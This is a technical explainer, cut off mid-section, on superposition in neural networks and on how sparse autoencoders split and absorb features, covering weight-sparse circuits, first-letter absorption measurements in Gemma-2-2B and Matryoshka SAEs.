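# Feature sparsity and circuit sparsity as training objectives for separating superposed concepts in neural networks

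## Superposition, features, circuits and three kinds of sparsity

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies, part by part, what a trained neural network computes. The single neuron is the obvious part to start with, but this approach mostly fails because a typical neuron in a language model fires on several unrelated things. Researchers have proposed a number of training objectives to separate these concepts. Nearly all of them enforce sparsity, which means that most of the numbers in some set must be zero, but they differ in which set they apply this to.

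A network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum to produce its activation. A common choice, ReLU, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. In a language model, they change with every token, which is a word or piece of a word. The activations of one layer on one token form a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have a residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Its entries are called channels. A transformer's ordinary neurons are grouped into blocks called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs).

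### Why one neuron fires on unrelated things

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to excite the neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate things, which suggests that it does not respond to a quality cats and cars share, such as sleekness. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. They make weights as well as activations hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that a connection between two neurons with five meanings each combines 25 connections into one number.

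The same essay shows this mixing across two consecutive layers of InceptionV1. The first has a neuron dedicated to detecting cars, which looks for windows above and wheels below. The next layer spreads the car information across several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and explained it as a way to save neurons, since no neuron has to be reserved for cars and a later layer can still tell whether a car or a dog is present as long as the two rarely appear together.

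*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a general hypothesis that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any neuron. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store many more concepts than it has neurons if their directions overlap slightly, with each neuron taking part in several concepts. The overlap causes interference, so when one concept is active, others with overlapping directions look slightly active too.

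Superposition lets a layer with two neurons represent three concepts, such as Korean text, citations and web requests, as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. To read a concept, we project the activation vector onto that concept's vector and set negative results to zero. The drawback is interference, because each concept's vector has a projection of −½ on each of the other two.

If only Korean text is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. Discarding the negatives gives exactly the right answer, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this holds at any strength. If a citation is also present at strength 1, each of the two concepts reads 1 − ½ = ½, so the reader finds the right pair, but at half strength. If the citation is weaker, say 0.4, it reads 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and is discarded too, so the output is the same as for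 Korean text alone at strength 0.8. If all three concepts are equally active, the arrows cancel and the output is the same as if none were present.

Some of this confusion comes from how the concepts are decoded. A decoder that assumed at most two concepts were active would identify the pairs correctly, since every point of the plane lies between just one pair of neighbouring arrows. No decoder can recover the concepts when all three are active and their arrows cancel.

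The arrangement is worthwhile because the concepts are rare. If each of three concepts appears independently on 1% of tokens, two or more appear together on about 0.03% of tokens. If each appears on half of all tokens, two or more appear together on 50% of tokens, which makes the arrangement useless.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training does find such arrangements. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions and then recover it as

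$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b),$$

where the columns of W are the feature directions and b is an adjustable offset. The training error weighted each feature by its importance. With five features, two dimensions and every feature always present, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% it kept all five, as a pentagon. The paper is candid that how much of this carries over to real networks is "very unclear".

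Counting polysemantic neurons does not measure superposition, because a neuron can be polysemantic without it. Shi and colleagues give the example of two concepts whose directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of the two neurons. Both neurons fire on both concepts, but the concepts' directions do not overlap and no information is lost.

### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions and only a few are active at once, the directions might be recoverable from activations alone. Bricken and colleagues tested this idea on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), wide networks with a single hidden layer that learn to rebuild an activation vector from a few active hidden units, or latents. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors.

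In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder turns an activation vector x into latent activations z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each column of the decoder matrix is one latent's direction, the candidate for a feature, and the b terms are learned offsets. Training minimises

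$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. It doesn't determine the latent activations on its own, because with more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of directions add up to the same x. The second term is the L1 norm of the latent activations, the sum of their absolute values, and is used to choose among these combinations. The constant λ sets its weight.

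The ideal sparsity penalty would be L0, the number of active latents. But finding the best solution under an L0 penalty is computationally intractable in general, and the count doesn't change when an activation goes from 0.9 to 0.8, so it provides no useful gradient. The L1 penalty is used instead because it varies smoothly with activation size, but it makes every active latent's activation too low, even when the SAE has found exactly the right direction. For a single latent with a direction of length one, a true strength of a and an activation of z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, a concept present at strength 1 produces an activation of 0.9.

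The alternative is to drop the penalty and fix the number of active latents directly. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) kept only the k largest hidden activations and set the others to zero. Gao and colleagues applied this rule, TopK, to language models. The loss is then reconstruction error alone, and k is the L0. To check for shrinkage, they froze the choice of active latents in trained SAEs and re-optimised only their values. The values rose on average in L1-trained SAEs but not in TopK ones.

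TopK also has drawbacks. It uses exactly k latents on every token, whether the token is a comma or a key step in a proof, and Gao and colleagues say this is probably not optimal. Latents can also die. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that a latent that drops out of the top k stops receiving any gradient, so nothing brings it back. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, but only 7% died in their largest SAE, which used two fixes and had 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations.

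Both versions are trained for accurate reconstruction and few active latents, but achieving both doesn't guarantee that the latents correspond to concepts. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could give every possible activation vector its own latent. This SAE would reconstruct activations perfectly with one latent active at a time, without explaining anything about them.

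### Circuits: nodes and edges

A circuit shows how a network uses the features it represents. It is the part of the network that carries out one behaviour, drawn as a graph. Olah and colleagues take neurons or directions as the nodes, and the weights between nodes in adjacent layers as the edges. An edge between two directions is a number, calculated by applying the weights to the earlier direction and measuring how much of the result lies along the later one.

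*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer and more literal definition of a circuit. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention layer (the part that moves information between tokens), or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a non-zero entry in a weight matrix. The simplest MLP circuit, one neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges. In an ordinary dense model, nearly every weight is non-zero, so this definition connects almost everything to everything else.

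So the number of edges depends on the choice of nodes, and it can change a great deal without any change in the network. Suppose two neurons feed two others through the weights

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

There are four edges between the neurons. Suppose one concept is "both neurons rise together" and the other is "one rises as the other falls". The matrix leaves the first pattern unchanged, triples the second, and never mixes the two, so there are only two edges between the concepts.

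### Activation, circuit and weight sparsity

In a short post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, first author on both OpenAI papers above, distinguishes three ideas that people tend to blur together as "sparsity". Activation sparsity, called feature sparsity here, means that each feature is active only occasionally. Circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most other features. Weight sparsity means that most of the model's weights are zero.

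It is easy to assume that activation sparsity brings circuit sparsity along with it. The three arrows from earlier show that it doesn't. Give the next layer three units, one to pick up each concept, and let each unit read along its concept's arrow. The connections are then:

| | Korean unit | Citation unit | Web-request unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean text | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| Citations | −½ | 1 | −½ |
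| Web requests | −½ | −½ | 1 |

Even if the concepts are very sparse, each active on only one token in a hundred, all nine connections are non-zero. Six of them are useless and exist only because the arrows overlap. Gao calls these interference weights. Choosing better units would not remove them. A unit that ignored both citations and web requests would have to read along a direction at right angles to both arrows, and no such direction exists in a plane, so connecting three concepts without interference requires a third dimension.

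The reverse combination is also possible. If each concept has its own dimension and its own unit, the table has three connections no matter how often the concepts occur.

An SAE's loss contains no term for the connections between latents. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) points out that when ordinary SAEs are placed before and after an MLP, the latents on both sides are sparse but the connections between them are dense. It adds a penalty on those connections. Transcoders also differ from plain SAEs, because they are trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. *Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, uses transcoders to build graphs of a model's computation.

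Weight sparsity is the crudest way to get few connections. Gao's claim that it implies circuit sparsity holds only if the model's own neurons and residual channels are taken as the features. If concepts were still spread across many neurons, having few weights between neurons would not mean having few connections between concepts. Gao and colleagues have reason to expect less spreading, because when a neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, representing a concept across many channels uses up scarce connections. The drawback, which Gao's post calls "a terrible cost", is that such models take a great deal of compute to train.

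Before they settled on SAEs, Bricken and colleagues trained models with sparse activations from the start, in the extreme case allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. In their explanation, a model with one on-off neuron faces four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires on both.

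The argument applies to weight-sparse models, which train on next-token prediction like any other language model, but not to SAEs, which train on squared reconstruction error. Weight-sparse models may be an exception, since a neuron with two unrelated meanings would often need connections for both, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

Each constraint rests on a different assumption about what distinguishes a concept. Feature sparsity assumes that most concepts worth representing are absent from most inputs, which is also what makes overlapping directions readable. SAEs trained this way are known to split some concepts into fragments and miss some instances of others. Circuit sparsity assumes that a real concept has few causes and few effects, so a unit connected to everything probably doesn't correspond to a single concept. Either assumption could fail for a given concept. Plenty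 of useful information, such as position in a sentence, is always present, and some concepts may affect a great many others.

The results are also hard to check because there is no settled definition of a concept. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively preferred a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. This is close to the ideal behind all of these methods, a network with one unit per concept. It is still an open question whether training towards that ideal should optimise for few active features, few connections between them, few non-zero weights, or some mixture.

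## How rewarding sparse features causes splitting and absorption

The experimenter chooses an SAE's width, and changing it changes which concepts the latents appear to represent. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on the same layer. In the SAE with 512 latents, a single latent responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, and the one with 16,384 had many more, a pattern they called feature splitting.

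The three latents in the middle SAE all fire on base64. One fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The researchers saw no pattern in the third until they decoded the strings it fired on and found ordinary text. The letter and digit latents both make further base64 characters more likely, but the digit latent raises the probability of digits much less. This is probably because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a lone digit is followed by something else.

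Latents for ordinary words also split. A latent in the smallest SAE fires on "the" in mathematical prose and promotes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". A narrower version in a larger SAE fires on "the" in machine learning text and promotes "dataset" and "classifier". One of the SAEs has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. Latents at one width can merge as well as divide at the next, so the splits don't form a tidy tree.

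### Two readings of splitting

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the narrow latents are closer to the truth. In their account, an SAE of unlimited width would return an ideal set of features. Many of these features are closely related and have nearly the same direction, and a small SAE has too few latents to represent them separately, so it merges each family into one latent. If so, a wider SAE would show the same features in finer detail, and choosing the "correct" number of latents would matter less than it seems to.

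They had some evidence for this. Latents for related concepts have similar directions. The narrow latents also predict different next words. The SAE's training never uses the model's output, so it can't have created the sensible match between what a latent fires on and what it predicts.

The rival reading is that many narrow latents are composites, which the SAE builds from broader concepts because activating one latent is sparser than activating several. Both readings are consistent with the latents' different predictions. If the model has one direction for "the" and another for machine learning, a latent that points along their sum will also promote "dataset" as the next word.

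Latents that represent combinations of concepts incur a lower sparsity penalty than latents that represent single concepts. Suppose every input has a language, French or German, and a topic, law or medicine. The four concepts have directions at right angles and always appear at strength 1. An SAE with four latents could give each concept its own latent, so that two latents are active on every input and their activations add up to 2. It could instead give each combination, such as French law, its own latent. Then only one latent is active on each input, and its activation is √2, or about 1.41, the length of the sum of two unit vectors at right angles. Both SAEs reconstruct every input exactly, but the combined latents halve the L0 and cut the L1 penalty by 29%.

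Both solutions need four latents here. With ten languages and ten topics, the separate solution would need 20 latents and the composite solution 100, so only a wide SAE would have room for all the composites. As the SAE grew, latents for "French law", "French medicine" and so on would replace its "French" latent. This would look just like the splitting that Bricken and colleagues observed, even though the model represented only 20 concepts.

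Learning these combinations is arguably not a mistake if a language never appears without a topic. The activations then give no evidence that languages and topics are the real parts, and the combinations describe the data equally well. But even if some inputs had a language and no topic, a wide enough SAE would still lower its sparsity penalty by adding combined features for the inputs that have both.

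*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that this incentive leads to the limiting case that Gao and colleagues described, with a separate latent for every activation vector. Suppose an SAE reconstructs an activation vector from two active latents with different directions. A single latent pointing at the same reconstruction would fit equally well with a smaller total activation, because one straight step is shorter than two steps in different directions. If adding latents carries no penalty, the L1 objective therefore favours adding that latent, and the same applies to the next vector. The only exceptions are vectors on the same ray from the SAE's learned offset, which can share a latent, and vectors very close to the offset, which need none.

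This complicates the conjecture about an ideal set of features. An SAE of unlimited width would return something close to a list of its training data rather than the model's concepts, however many there were. Real SAEs are far narrower, and at some intermediate width the latents might still match the model's concepts fairly well, but the loss doesn't show which width that is.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found that an SAE split a property that almost certainly has no finer parts. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The model has to represent, among other things, which name came first, a yes-or-no property. According to Shi and colleagues, the SAE spread this property over at least ten latents, each active on a small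 set of prompts with nothing obvious in common.

A toy model from the same work shows that the objective alone can cause this. Its data are two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, one for each value of a yes-or-no concept. An SAE with 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined loss than the best two-latent SAE at every sparsity penalty tested up to a weight of about 7. The extra latents presumably lower the loss by fitting the random scatter within each cloud, which doesn't represent any concept.

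Other evidence suggests that both readings are partly right. Shi and colleagues describe two tests by Leask and colleagues. In one, they took latents from a large SAE that were unlike any in a smaller SAE and added them to the smaller one. Reconstruction error fell by about 10%, so the larger SAE had captured some features that the smaller one had missed altogether. In the other, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. With only 2,304 latents, about four of them active per direction, the second SAE explained 55% of the variance. Many narrow latents therefore look like sums of a few shared components. But the test examined only the SAE's decoder, so it can't show that the model uses those components separately.

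Researchers would have to intervene on the split latents to find out whether the model treats them differently. Shi and colleagues found no study that had established this for the ten latents in GPT-2. Until someone does, the splitting of a concept is little evidence of how the model represents it.

### Why a general latent goes silent

Absorption is worse than splitting, which at least leaves a concept covered. In absorption, a latent for a general concept remains and seems to work, but it does not activate on some cases that it should cover. This arises when one concept implies another. For example, every labrador is a dog, so "labrador" (the child) never occurs without "dog" (the parent).

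Suppose "dog" is present on 25% of inputs and "labrador" on 5%, their directions are at right angles, and each has strength 1. Separate latents for the two concepts reconstruct the inputs perfectly, and both activate on an input about a labrador. The reconstruction is also perfect if the labrador latent's direction is the sum of "labrador" and "dog" and the dog latent switches off whenever a labrador is present.

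| Input | Share of inputs | Separate latents, L0 and L1 | Labrador latent carries both, L0 | Labrador latent carries both, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, not a labrador | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Labrador | 5% | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| No dog | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average per input | | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The L1 column assumes that decoder directions have length one, as they do in many SAEs. The sum of the two concepts has length √2, so the labrador latent needs an activation of 1.41 to produce it, which is still less than the total of 2 when both latents fire. The SAE's loss is therefore lower, even though the dog latent no longer fires on a fifth of all dogs.

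Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect and gave a proof that it lowers the loss. Write p for the parent's direction, c for the child's, and δ for the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). In their construction the parent's latent reads along p − δc, so the child's presence pushes it down. The child's latent reads along c and writes c + δp. When both concepts are present, the two activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the output is

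$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c,$$

which is exact for every δ. The expected L1 penalty for the dog example is

$$0.20 + 0.05\,(2-\delta) = 0.30 - 0.05\,\delta .$$

Each step towards absorption makes the penalty smaller, down to 0.25 at δ = 1.

Part of the saving in the proof comes from letting the child's decoder direction grow longer than one, since a longer direction needs less activation to have the same effect. With unit-length directions, the penalty still falls all the way from δ = 0 to δ = 1, but only to about 0.27. A larger limitation, which Shi and colleagues point out, is that the proof compares only SAEs within one family, with no biases, directions at right angles and every concept at strength 1. It shows that absorbing beats not absorbing within that family, but not that the best of all possible SAEs absorbs or that training would lead to absorption.

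Chanin and colleagues tested the training part on artificial data. They used four concepts with directions at right angles in 50 dimensions, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each, and trained an SAE with four latents. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made one of the rarer concepts occur only with the common one, at the same overall rate of 5%. The common concept's latent stopped activating whenever the rarer concept was present, and the rarer concept's latent represented the sum of both directions. The other two latents still recovered their concepts perfectly.

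This makes the cause fairly clear, since the concepts were equally rare in both runs and only their co-occurrence differed. But the conditions were unusually clean, and real concepts vary in strength. When the parent's strength varied, absorption became partial. With both concepts at strength 1, the parent's latent activated at 0.22, down from 1 when the parent was alone. Its activation fell to 0.12 with the parent at 0.9, and to zero with the parent at 0.75. These values are consistent with the child's latent always contributing about 0.78 of the parent and the parent's latent supplying any remainder.

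Absorption can also occur when the hierarchy is imperfect. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent was still weaker when the child was present, at 0.67. Removing the L1 penalty doesn't prevent absorption either. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption on a similar data set when they trained a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents. Here the reward for absorption is indirect, because covering two concepts with one latent frees a place for another latent, which reduces the error elsewhere.

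### When a pair of latents is stable

Dorrell's paper examines what must be true of any set of latents that training could settle on, rather than showing that one particular alternative has a lower loss. At minimum, no small change can lower the loss.

Separate latents for "dog" and "labrador" fail this test. Suppose we tilt the labrador latent's direction towards "dog" by 0.1 and reduce the dog latent's activation by 0.1 whenever a labrador is present. The reconstruction stays the same, and the labrador latent's activation grows by only about 0.005, from 1 to √1.01. Total activation therefore falls, so the separate latents aren't even a local optimum. If labradors sometimes occurred without dogs, the tilted latent would add a little "dog" where there was none. Cancelling it would require a dog activation of −0.1, which ReLU doesn't allow.

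Dorrell turns this into a general condition. For two latents whose directions are at an angle θ, divide the second latent's activation by its average and subtract 1:

$$\tilde z_2 = \frac{z_2}{\text{average of } z_2} - 1 .$$

This is −1 whenever the second latent is off. Across inputs where the first latent is off, z̃₂ has a smallest and a largest value, and the pair can be stable only if −cos θ lies between them. The same must hold with the latents swapped.

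For the separate latents, θ is 90 degrees, so −cos θ is 0. If "dog" and "labrador" were independent, the labrador latent would sometimes be active while the dog latent was off. If the labrador latent's average activation were 0.05, z̃₂ would range from −1 to 1/0.05 − 1 = 19, which includes 0, so the pair would pass. In the true hierarchy, the labrador latent is never active while the dog latent is off, so z̃₂ is always −1 in those cases and the pair fails. It would pass only if −cos θ were also −1, which would make the two directions identical.

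After absorption, the latents stand for "labrador" and "dog that isn't a labrador", and they are never active together. Their directions are 45 degrees apart, so −cos θ is about −0.71. While the dog latent is off, z̃₂ again ranges from −1 to 19, and the pair passes. With the latents swapped, the range is −1 to 4, and the pair also passes.

On this view, splitting and absorption solve the same problem in different ways. An SAE can split "dog" into one latent for each breed, or it can keep a "dog" latent that fires only for breeds without their own latent. Both replace a hierarchy with mutually exclusive categories, which L1-trained SAEs can represent stably. So the lack of a latent covering every case of a broad concept is not evidence that the model lacks that concept.

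Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small's residual stream. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, about 14 million pairs, none broke it on the kind of data the SAE was trained on. Training had arranged the latents to avoid such pairs in that data, but some pairs did break the condition on French and German Wikipedia and on code, and these tended to be hierarchies. For example, a latent that responds to French loan words in English text fired very widely on French Wikipedia, including every time a latent for "as" or "like" fired.

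The theory lets each latent's activation take any value, whereas a real SAE has to compute it with an encoder. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient. A single example of the labrador feature without the dog feature is enough to widen the range, so a pair of features can meet the condition and still show partial absorption, as happened in the toy experiment where the child occurred alone 5% of the time. The theory fills part of the gap in the earlier proof because it rules out the separate solution for strict hierarchies, but experiments are needed to determine which of the alternatives an actual SAE learns.

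### Measuring absorption with first letters

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in a language model using the first letter of a token as the concept. They chose it because the right answers are known and easy to check, there are plenty of examples, and the hierarchy is strict, since the word "short" always starts with S.

They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind, and the published SAEs for its residual stream, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. They gave the model a few worked examples and asked for the first letter of a new word, a task it does well. For comparison, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) for each letter on labelled activations from the model. Then they looked for the SAE latent that best matched each probe.

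There was usually an obvious match, but no SAE's latents did as well as the probes. In very sparse (low-L0) SAEs, the latents had high precision but low recall. When they fired, the letter was nearly always right, but they missed many words. In less sparse SAEs, the latents had high recall but low precision.

One latent in a layer 3 SAE with an L0 of 59 illustrates the first kind of failure. It fires on most tokens that start with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short". A different latent fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". This second latent's direction is only weakly aligned with the probe for "starts with S". Their cosine is 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But its activation on "short" is about five times the main latent's usual activation, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction.

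The model relies on the first-letter information in this latent, which anyone would have labelled "short". Chanin and colleagues scored the model's answers by the logit (the raw output score) of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. Ablating the "short" latent cut this score by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. After they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, ablating it had no significant effect. The paper also mentions a similar case, an "Einstein" latent that Bussmann and colleagues broke down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

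A count of such cases has to leave out harmless splitting. In one SAE, for example, "starts with L" had split into a latent for capital L and one for lowercase l, which together covered the concept. To detect splitting, the researchers used k-sparse probing, which trains a classifier on only the k most useful latents. If increasing k by one raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted the extra latent as part of a split.

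They then looked for tokens on which all k latents were silent although the probe recognised the letter. For each token they estimated the effect of ablating every active latent. They counted it as absorption if the most influential latent had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's. The absorption rate is

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{tokens with absorption}}{\text{tokens the probe classifies correctly}},$$

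where the denominator includes only tokens that do start with the letter in question.

Chanin and colleagues found some absorption in every SAE they tested. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, and Shi and colleagues put the highest averages at about 0.35. The rate varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs they trained themselves on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, using an L1 penalty on both and TopK on Llama.

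The figure of 0.35 could be too low, because the definition ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent fires weakly. It could also be too high, because the researchers set the thresholds by hand and, as Shi and colleagues note, didn't estimate the measure's false positive rate. The method also stops working from about layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has already moved the information about the letter to the position where it will answer.

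The bigger uncertainty is whether spelling is typical. Each word implies its first letter without exception, and SAEs tend to have many latents for single words, so first letters are close to a worst case. A concept such as "the speaker is being sarcastic" has fewer strict sub-cases, and the toy experiments suggest that its latent would activate more weakly on some cases but not switch off completely. The 0.35 figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of cases that SAE latents miss in general, but the rise with width and sparsity matches the arithmetic.

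### What absorption costs

The obvious use for an SAE latent is monitoring. Suppose a company uses one latent to detect questions about poisons, and the SAE also has a latent for questions about ricin. If the ricin latent has absorbed the poison latent, the poison latent won't fire on questions about ricin. The usual check is to read the texts on which a latent fires most strongly, but that would miss this failure because all of those texts would be about poisons. Likewise, the dog latent in the dog example is right every time it fires but misses 20% of dogs.

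The missing cases tend to be familiar, specific instances. A case goes missing only if the SAE has given it its own latent, which improves the training objective mainly when the case is common in the training data. Someone who knew all the absorbing latents could add them to the monitor, but finding them takes labelled examples, and anyone with enough of those can train a probe directly. In the first-letter tests, the probe was better than any single latent.

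Absorption may also interfere with editing. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model named by setting the true letter's latent to zero and activating the latent for another letter. With the best SAEs, this worked well on average, but it worked completely on some tokens and not at all on others. It also worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000. Absorption would explain both results, since setting an already inactive latent to zero does nothing, but the experiment didn't test this directly.

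Changing the SAE's settings helps only up to a point. A narrower SAE absorbs less, but Shi and colleagues describe the opposite fault, called hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents merges correlated concepts. Raising L0 also reduces absorption, but it makes some latents fire on the wrong things. Several SAEs have been redesigned to change what training rewards, for instance by making a small group of latents reconstruct the activations without the rest.

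Circuits become harder to trace because one concept no longer corresponds to one node. To follow a computation that depends on "starts with S", a researcher has to track the main latent and every word latent that carries part of the same direction, each with its own connections to the next layer.

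## The case for keeping feature sparsity and repairing it

Many researchers have responded to splitting and absorption by changing how they train SAEs, while still requiring that few latents be active. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case for this approach in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They concede that sparsity is an imperfect proxy for interpretability, but call the faults "artifacts of myopic training objectives" and argue that simple changes to training can overcome them.

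On this view, sparse activity is still good evidence of concepts, but more than one set of latents can produce it. The ordinary loss is slightly lower when a dog latent doesn't fire on labradors than when it fires on all dogs, so the remedy is to add a term to the loss that reverses this difference.

Keeping feature sparsity is also more practical. Researchers can train an SAE on an existing model, even one as large as GPT-4, but they have to train a weight-sparse model from scratch. If a modest change to the SAE's loss is enough to repair feature sparsity, the extra compute is hard to justify.

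### Nested dictionaries

With an ordinary SAE, the experimenter has to choose between a narrow width, which misses breeds, and a wide one, where the "dog" latent fails to fire on some dogs. Widening an SAE also adds fewer new concepts than new latents. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding by Leask and colleagues that when an SAE's width was doubled, only a third of the larger SAE's latents represented new concepts.

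A Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, trains narrow and wide dictionaries together (a dictionary is a set of latents with their directions). The latents have a fixed order. In the version for Gemma-2-2B, the smallest dictionary is the first 2,048 latents, the next is the first 6,144, and the largest is all 65,536, with two more in between. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation vector without help from any later latent. Apart from a small term that revives dead latents, the loss is

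$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of dictionary sizes. Sparsity comes from BatchTopK, which applies the TopK rule to a whole batch at once instead of to each input.

The dog example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the small dictionary has the dog latent and only the large one has the labrador latent. On a labrador, the small dictionary can't produce the "labrador" part of the activation, so its squared error is at least 1 if its latent points exactly along "dog". If the dog latent doesn't fire on labradors, the small dictionary outputs nothing and the error is 2. Labradors make up 5% of inputs, so absorption adds 0.05 to the average loss. This is more than the reduction in L1 penalty from the earlier calculation, which was about 0.03λ, or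 0.006 when λ is 0.2. If the penalty also applies to the small dictionary, the reduction is still only 0.016.

The protection works only when a dictionary boundary falls between the parent and the child. If "dog" and "labrador" are both among the first 2,048 latents, every dictionary contains both or neither, so the old incentive remains. Bussmann and colleagues also tried moving the boundaries by drawing the sizes at random for each batch, but fixed sizes scored slightly better on Gemma.

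The first test used artificial data with a strict hierarchy. An ordinary SAE showed absorption again, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true concepts almost exactly. The second test used a small transformer trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the female-words latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a female-words latent that still fired on "Lily".

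The main test measured first-letter absorption in SAEs trained on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. With 40 latents active on average, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. However, it explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. When Bussmann and colleagues increased the width from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse.

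This is strong evidence that width alone doesn't cause absorption. Nabeshima and a second group developed the design independently and gave it the same name. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes their results as replicating each other.

### The right number of active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice that trades sparsity against accuracy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the wrong features to a form of feature hedging, which they and Dulka had earlier described in SAEs with too few latents.

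Suppose a fifth of dog inputs are labradors, and an SAE has room for a dog latent but not for a labrador latent. If the dog latent points exactly along "dog", it leaves out the "labrador" component of every labrador input, and the average squared error per dog input is 0.20. If the latent tilts 13 degrees towards "labrador", the error on labradors falls by more than the error on other dogs rises. The average drops to 0.15, but the latent no longer represents "dog" alone. Hedging is in this sense the reverse of absorption, because part of the child feature ends up in the parent's latent.

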